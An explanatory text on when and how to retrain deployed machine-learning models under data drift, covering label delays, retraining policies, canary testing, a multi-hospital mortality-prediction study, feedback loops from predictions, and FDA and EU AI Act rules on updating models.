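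Late labels can even harm a model that keeps changing before they arrive. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) tested a form of test-time adaptation that requests labels for some batches. In the worst case, its error rose from 58% with immediate labels to 93% with a delay of 200 batches. By the time the labels arrived, the model had changed too much from the version that requested them.

### A fixed schedule or an alarm

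A fixed retraining schedule is easy to plan and staff, but it may mean retraining a model that still works or leaving a failing one in use for months. Retraining when an alarm goes off can fix a failing model sooner. However, an alarm that monitors inputs may react to harmless changes, and one that monitors accuracy has to wait for the labels.

Staff can prepare for some changes in advance. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that a team of clinicians and technicians track planned changes, such as new software or a revised coding standard. If staff know that a laboratory code will change on 1 March, they can map the new code to the old one before then. Davis and colleagues point out that other shifts cannot be corrected until enough data from the new conditions have accumulated.

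An alarm therefore shouldn't always lead to immediate retraining. On the day after B introduces the treatment, every available label still comes from before it. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, propose a policy that retrains only when three conditions hold:

1. A detector has signalled a change.
2. Labels have arrived for at least 70% of a training window that starts at the estimated time of the change.
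3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount.

If only the first condition holds, the system alerts staff and keeps the current model. With the default window of 2,700 cases, B would need 1,890 labelled patients from after the change. At 1,000 patients a month and a fourteen-day delay, that takes about ten weeks. Meanwhile, B can refer the affected patients to a doctor or adjust their risks by hand.

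Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the decision as a forecast of costs. They add up the error rate of the model in use in each period and a charge α for each retraining. An α of 0.1 makes one retraining as costly as 10 extra percentage points of error for one period. Their method works as follows:

1. Test models trained in past periods on the data of later periods.
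2. Fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error from when it was trained, when it is used and how much the data have changed.
3. Forecast the total future cost with and without retraining now, including the uncertainty.
4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

They compared it with three detectors that trigger retraining and with three versions of CARA, an earlier method that also considers costs. Over a range of values of α, the new method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. CARA was slightly better on flight delays. These are some of the results for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall:

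| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN detector, permissive threshold | 1.2 | 72% | 2.39 | 1.2 | 72% | 3.32 |
| CARA, cumulative version | 0.3 | 67% | 2.68 | 0.0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| Cost forecast | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0.0 | 66% | 2.68 |

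The detector retrained equally often regardless of the cost, so it was the most expensive of these methods when retraining costs were high. The forecasting method almost matched the best schedule in that case. When retraining was cheap, the forecasting method retrained less than half as often as it should have, so a team with cheap retraining may do well enough by retraining often. The method also assumes that each period's labels arrive before the next decision, so it does not handle long delays.

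Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, did test delays. Their system uses a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial when an update is worth its cost. The task was to predict which flights would arrive more than 15 minutes late, in batches of 200. All the policies updated the same simple linear model:

| Policy | Share of batches with an update | Update time | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
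|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 batches | 9.9% | 2.29 s | 0.172 | 50.9% |
| After three high drift readings in a row | 11.5% | 1.85 s | 0.155 | 50.0% |
| Bandit algorithm | 1.6% | 0.27 s | 0.207 | 50.6% |

The bandit policy's F1 score went from 0.206 to 0.223 when labels were delayed by ten batches, but this is weak evidence that delays are harmless. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on late and punctual flights, was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model had little accuracy to lose. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would give an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any of the policies achieved. The study shows that the bandit saved computing time, but not that it kept a useful model accurate.

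Retraining less often may suit lenders because they need approval for every new model. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) used 1.35 million loans from 2007 to 2018 to compare yearly retraining on the previous three years of data with a policy that retrains only after a severe change in the data. After a moderate change, the policy recalibrates the predicted risks if they have become inaccurate. Assuming a retraining costs five times as much as a recalibration, the policy reduced costs by about 73%, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers. The model's accuracy also varied less from year to year.

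The saving is probably overstated. Rahman and Tabassum chose the thresholds after comparing their results over the same years, which a lender cannot do in advance. They also trained each year's model on the previous year's outcomes, although many loans take longer than a year to mature.

### Which data to train on, and how much of the model to change

A short training window contains only recent cases, but there may be too few of them. Suppose that accuracy falls by 0.5 points for each month that the training cases age. Cases in a window of W months are on average W/2 months older than the newest, so their age lowers accuracy by 0.25W points. Suppose also that having limited data lowers it by 6/W points. The total loss is then 3.5 points for a two-month window, about 2.5 for a five-month window and 3.5 for a twelve-month window. If accuracy fell by only 0.1 points a month, the best window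 would be about eleven months. Rare outcomes also favour longer windows, because a model that predicts deaths learns mainly from the patients who died.

After an abrupt change, the start of the window matters more than its length. If B introduces the treatment in March, half of a six-month window that ends in May predates the treatment. A model trained on that window would predict a risk between the old and new risks for patients with low blood pressure. B can start the window in March, or keep the older cases and add an input that records whether the treatment was available. The second option lets the model use the old data for everything the treatment did not change.

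How much of the model to change depends on how many labels there are. Recalibration needs the fewest, since B would have to estimate only one number if the treatment halved every patient's risk. Among 1,000 labelled patients, a death rate of 2.5% has a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, which is enough to distinguish it from the old rate of 5%. But if only patients with low blood pressure benefit, a single correction makes the predictions for everyone else too low. Fine-tuning can learn such differences from a moderate number of labels. Training from scratch removes the old relation completely, but it needs enough new data to relearn whatever has stayed the same.

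Fine-tuning on recent cases can also make a model less accurate on cases it used to predict well. A model updated every month through the summer may predict poorly for influenza patients by December, and testing it on summer patients would not reveal the problem. Mixing older cases into the training data prevents this if the hospital is allowed to keep them. If privacy rules require the hospital to delete old records, it can keep the older model instead and test each update on last winter's patients before deleting their records.

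### Testing the new model before release

A retrained model can be worse than the old one, especially if the apparent drift was a fault in the data. If B retrains while its laboratory link is broken and missing results appear as normal, the new model underestimates how much a normal result lowers risk, and this error remains after engineers repair the link.

Sadeghian and colleagues therefore test every new model in two stages, a practice that software engineers call a canary release. The new model first handles 20% of cases, then all of them, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The system returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, or if the inputs look corrupted. At the end, it keeps the new model only if

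z = (a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

where a is the number of cases that only the new model got right, and b is the number that only the old one got right. If a is 60 and b is 40, z is 2 and the new model passes. Cases on which both models were right or both were wrong do not affect the comparison. The bar is low, since a new model that is no better than the old one passes about 16% of the time.

Testing takes time because each stage has to wait for its own labels. If the detector responds quickly, the full cycle lasts about

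(τ + training cases) + (τ + first-stage cases) + (τ + second-stage cases)

where every term is a number of cases, and τ is the number that arrive during one label delay. The delay counts three times. With the default settings, the cycle needs 1,890 training cases and 2,100 test cases. At 1,000 patients a month, hospital B would need about four months to collect them, plus six weeks for the three delays. A lender with a twelve-month outcome would spend three years on the delays alone. If the next change comes before the cycle ends, the new model is out of date when it is released.

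Experiments on 13 data streams show that such caution can worsen the overall result. When one retraining was penalized as much as one wrong prediction, leaving out the two-stage test improved the result on 11 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full policy beat periodic retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no retraining on four streams, each within a limited range of penalties. On a stream of corrupted data, where the ability to return to the old model should have helped most, the full policy did worse than policies that simply retrained.

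These results count every wrong prediction equally. A hospital may still prefer to test, because a faulty model could harm many patients at once. It can avoid added delay by testing on past cases, though this keeps the newest labels out of training until the test is over. For example, B could train on labelled patients up to March and test on those from April and May.

If experts can label cases on request, a team can check the current model's error sooner. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. If the bound is acceptable, the system makes only corrections that use few resources. Otherwise it withholds predictions and moves towards retraining or returning to an earlier model. This suits a diagnosis that a doctor can make from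 the chart, but not a fourteen-day outcome, which no expert can label before the fourteen days have passed.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test to the case of hospital B. The study used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, a neural network predicted whether the patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks, using 91 inputs that included laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. For the main simulation, the network trained on data from 2010 to 2018 and made predictions for 2019 and 2020.

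The detector compared the model's predicted probabilities for source and target patients using a two-sample test, so it used no outcomes from the new data. The researchers had chosen this combination after trying several on artificial shifts. The detector found differences between age groups, between patients from nursing homes and other patients, and between types of hospital. It also detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered the BNP and D-dimer blood tests. It did not detect a difference between men and women, or a shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test.

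Comparing data from the whole pandemic did not set off an alarm, but a fourteen-day rolling window showed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave. A long comparison period can therefore hide a change that lasts a few weeks.

Several of the shifts were harmful. For patients with respiratory disease, AUC fell by 0.12 after the changes in blood testing. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but a model moved from community to academic hospitals lost 0.05 in AUC among patients aged 65 or older. Subasri and colleagues suggest that community hospitals' larger share of nursing home patients may be one reason.

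One study compared three ways of adapting a model to each hospital, which were training on all seven hospitals, training on one type of hospital, and fine-tuning the last layer. Training on all seven raised AUC by about 0.04 for both academic and community hospitals. Community hospitals gained slightly more, 0.05, from a model trained only on community hospitals. Fine-tuning by hospital type helped at every site but one, where leaving out one particular hospital's data worked best. Adding more community data during fine-tuning steadily reduced accuracy at academic hospitals, so the model was forgetting one population as it learned another.

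The researchers then simulated updates from March 2019 to August 2020. Updates triggered by the detector worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best settings were to update every 120 days on the previous 60 days of data and to use 1,000 admissions in each test for a shift. Longer training led to forgetting and overfitting. Training on all recent patients worked better than training only on those the model had predicted correctly or only on those it had flagged.

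A newly opened hospital could run the detector, which needed no labels, as soon as it had enough patients, but it could not fine-tune or update the model until it knew their outcomes. Subasri and colleagues chose a 60-day period partly to allow for delays in obtaining and reporting outcomes.

The size of the benefit from updating is unclear. The paper reports that updating during the pandemic raised AUC by 0.44 over a locked model. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. Yet the paper says the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. The 0.44 figure may be a misprint or refer to something other than the average gain, so it is not a usable estimate of the benefit unless the supplement or a correction explains it. The settings also seem to have been chosen using data from the same period as the reported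 results, which would exaggerate the gain.

The simulation used past records, so no doctor saw the model's predictions. It could not show what happens when predictions affect care, which Subasri and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

### When predictions change the labels

Suppose a group of patients at B has a 40% risk of death, and an intervention halves it. Doctors intervene whenever the model predicts a risk above 30%. The first model correctly predicts 40%, all the patients get the intervention, and 20% die. A model retrained on these outcomes predicts 20%, so the doctors stop intervening, and 40% die. The next model predicts 40% again. Each model accurately describes its training data, but every second model leads doctors to withhold the intervention from patients who need it.

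Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such a cycle settles down. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Retraining is certain to approach a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model:

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change.

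In the example, ε has no finite value, because a tiny change in the prediction around 30% changes every patient's treatment. Suppose instead that doctors treat a share of the patients equal to the predicted risk p. The death rate, and so the next model's prediction, is then

0.4 × (1 − 0.5p)

Starting from 40%, the predictions move to 32%, then 33.6%, then 33.3%, where they stay. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.2, so each retraining cuts the distance to the final value by four fifths.

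A stable model can still mislead. The 33.3% is the correct death rate given how doctors now respond, but the risk without intervention is still 40%, so a doctor who wants to know the risk of doing nothing will get too low an estimate. Monitoring can also mislead, because if the original model predicts 40% and the intervention succeeds, only 20% of the patients die and the model appears to overestimate risk. An alarm based on accuracy may then trigger retraining that removes the benefit.

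Predictions can also alter the labels without changing the patients. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam and colleagues (2022) studied models retrained on labels influenced by their own earlier mistakes. Suppose the sepsis model would wrongly flag 5% of patients without sepsis if it trained on correct labels. Doctors accept 80% of the false flags and record sepsis, and the next model learns these errors in addition to its own 5%. Over successive updates, the false-positive rate rises to 9%, then 12.2%, and approaches 25%. If doctors accepted only half of the false flags, it would level off at 10%. Measuring accuracy against the recorded diagnoses would hide much of the increase.

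The selective labels problem, in which decisions determine which outcomes are observed, creates a third feedback loop. If a lender's model wrongly rejects a group of applicants, retraining on accepted applicants cannot correct the mistake.

The proposed remedies all obtain some labels that the model has not influenced:

- For treatment effects, B can record each prediction and each intervention, then train a model to predict the risk without the intervention. This requires comparable patients who did and did not receive it. If doctors choose whom to treat partly by frailty that nobody records, the estimate will be biased.
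- B can also hide the predictions for a small random group of patients and retrain on their outcomes. This removes the model's influence but may deprive those patients of a useful warning. B could limit the group to patients near the threshold, where doctors are least sure that intervening helps.
- For diagnoses, doctors can record their own judgement before they see the prediction, or reviewers who have not seen it can label a random sample of charts.
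- A lender can accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. The German bank that refused 5,780 applicants could have accepted 5% of them, or 289 people, and counted each of their outcomes 20 times in training. The price is the extra defaults among those loans.

Feedback also affects tests of a new model. If the old model's predictions guide treatment while the new one runs in the background, they influence the outcomes used to judge both models. When a patient survives because the old model's high-risk prediction led to treatment, that prediction will look wrong, and a low-risk prediction from the new model will look right.

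### When the law lets a deployed model change

Subasri and colleagues noted that regulation did not clearly define which parts of a clinical AI system may change after authorisation. American and European law now have partly similar rules that allow a developer to update a model without a new assessment if the regulator or assessor has already examined the plan for the update.

In the United States, medical device manufacturers can get planned changes authorised in advance under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how to do this for AI-enabled devices in final guidance in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their expected benefits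 and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

A plan for the fourteen-day model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every 120 days on outcomes from the previous 60 days, and to release the new version only if it passes specified tests overall and in each age group. The plan could cover updates that software applies automatically and updates that differ between hospitals. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, so the plan could not turn the model into a test for sepsis. The manufacturer may need a new authorisation to retrain in a way that the plan does not describe.

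The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies a similar rule to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires providers of these systems to address accuracy and also to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

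Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider. If B retrains hospital A's model outside the original plan, B may have to meet those duties. European law on medical devices applies separately. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of most high-risk obligations and August 2027 for those on products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing both dates, so developers need to check which dates apply.

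Periodic retraining fits these rules better than test-time adaptation. A manufacturer can test each quarterly model before release, but nobody can separately test each version of a model that changes after every batch of patients. A plan for such a system would have to limit how much the model may change and define when it must return to an approved version.
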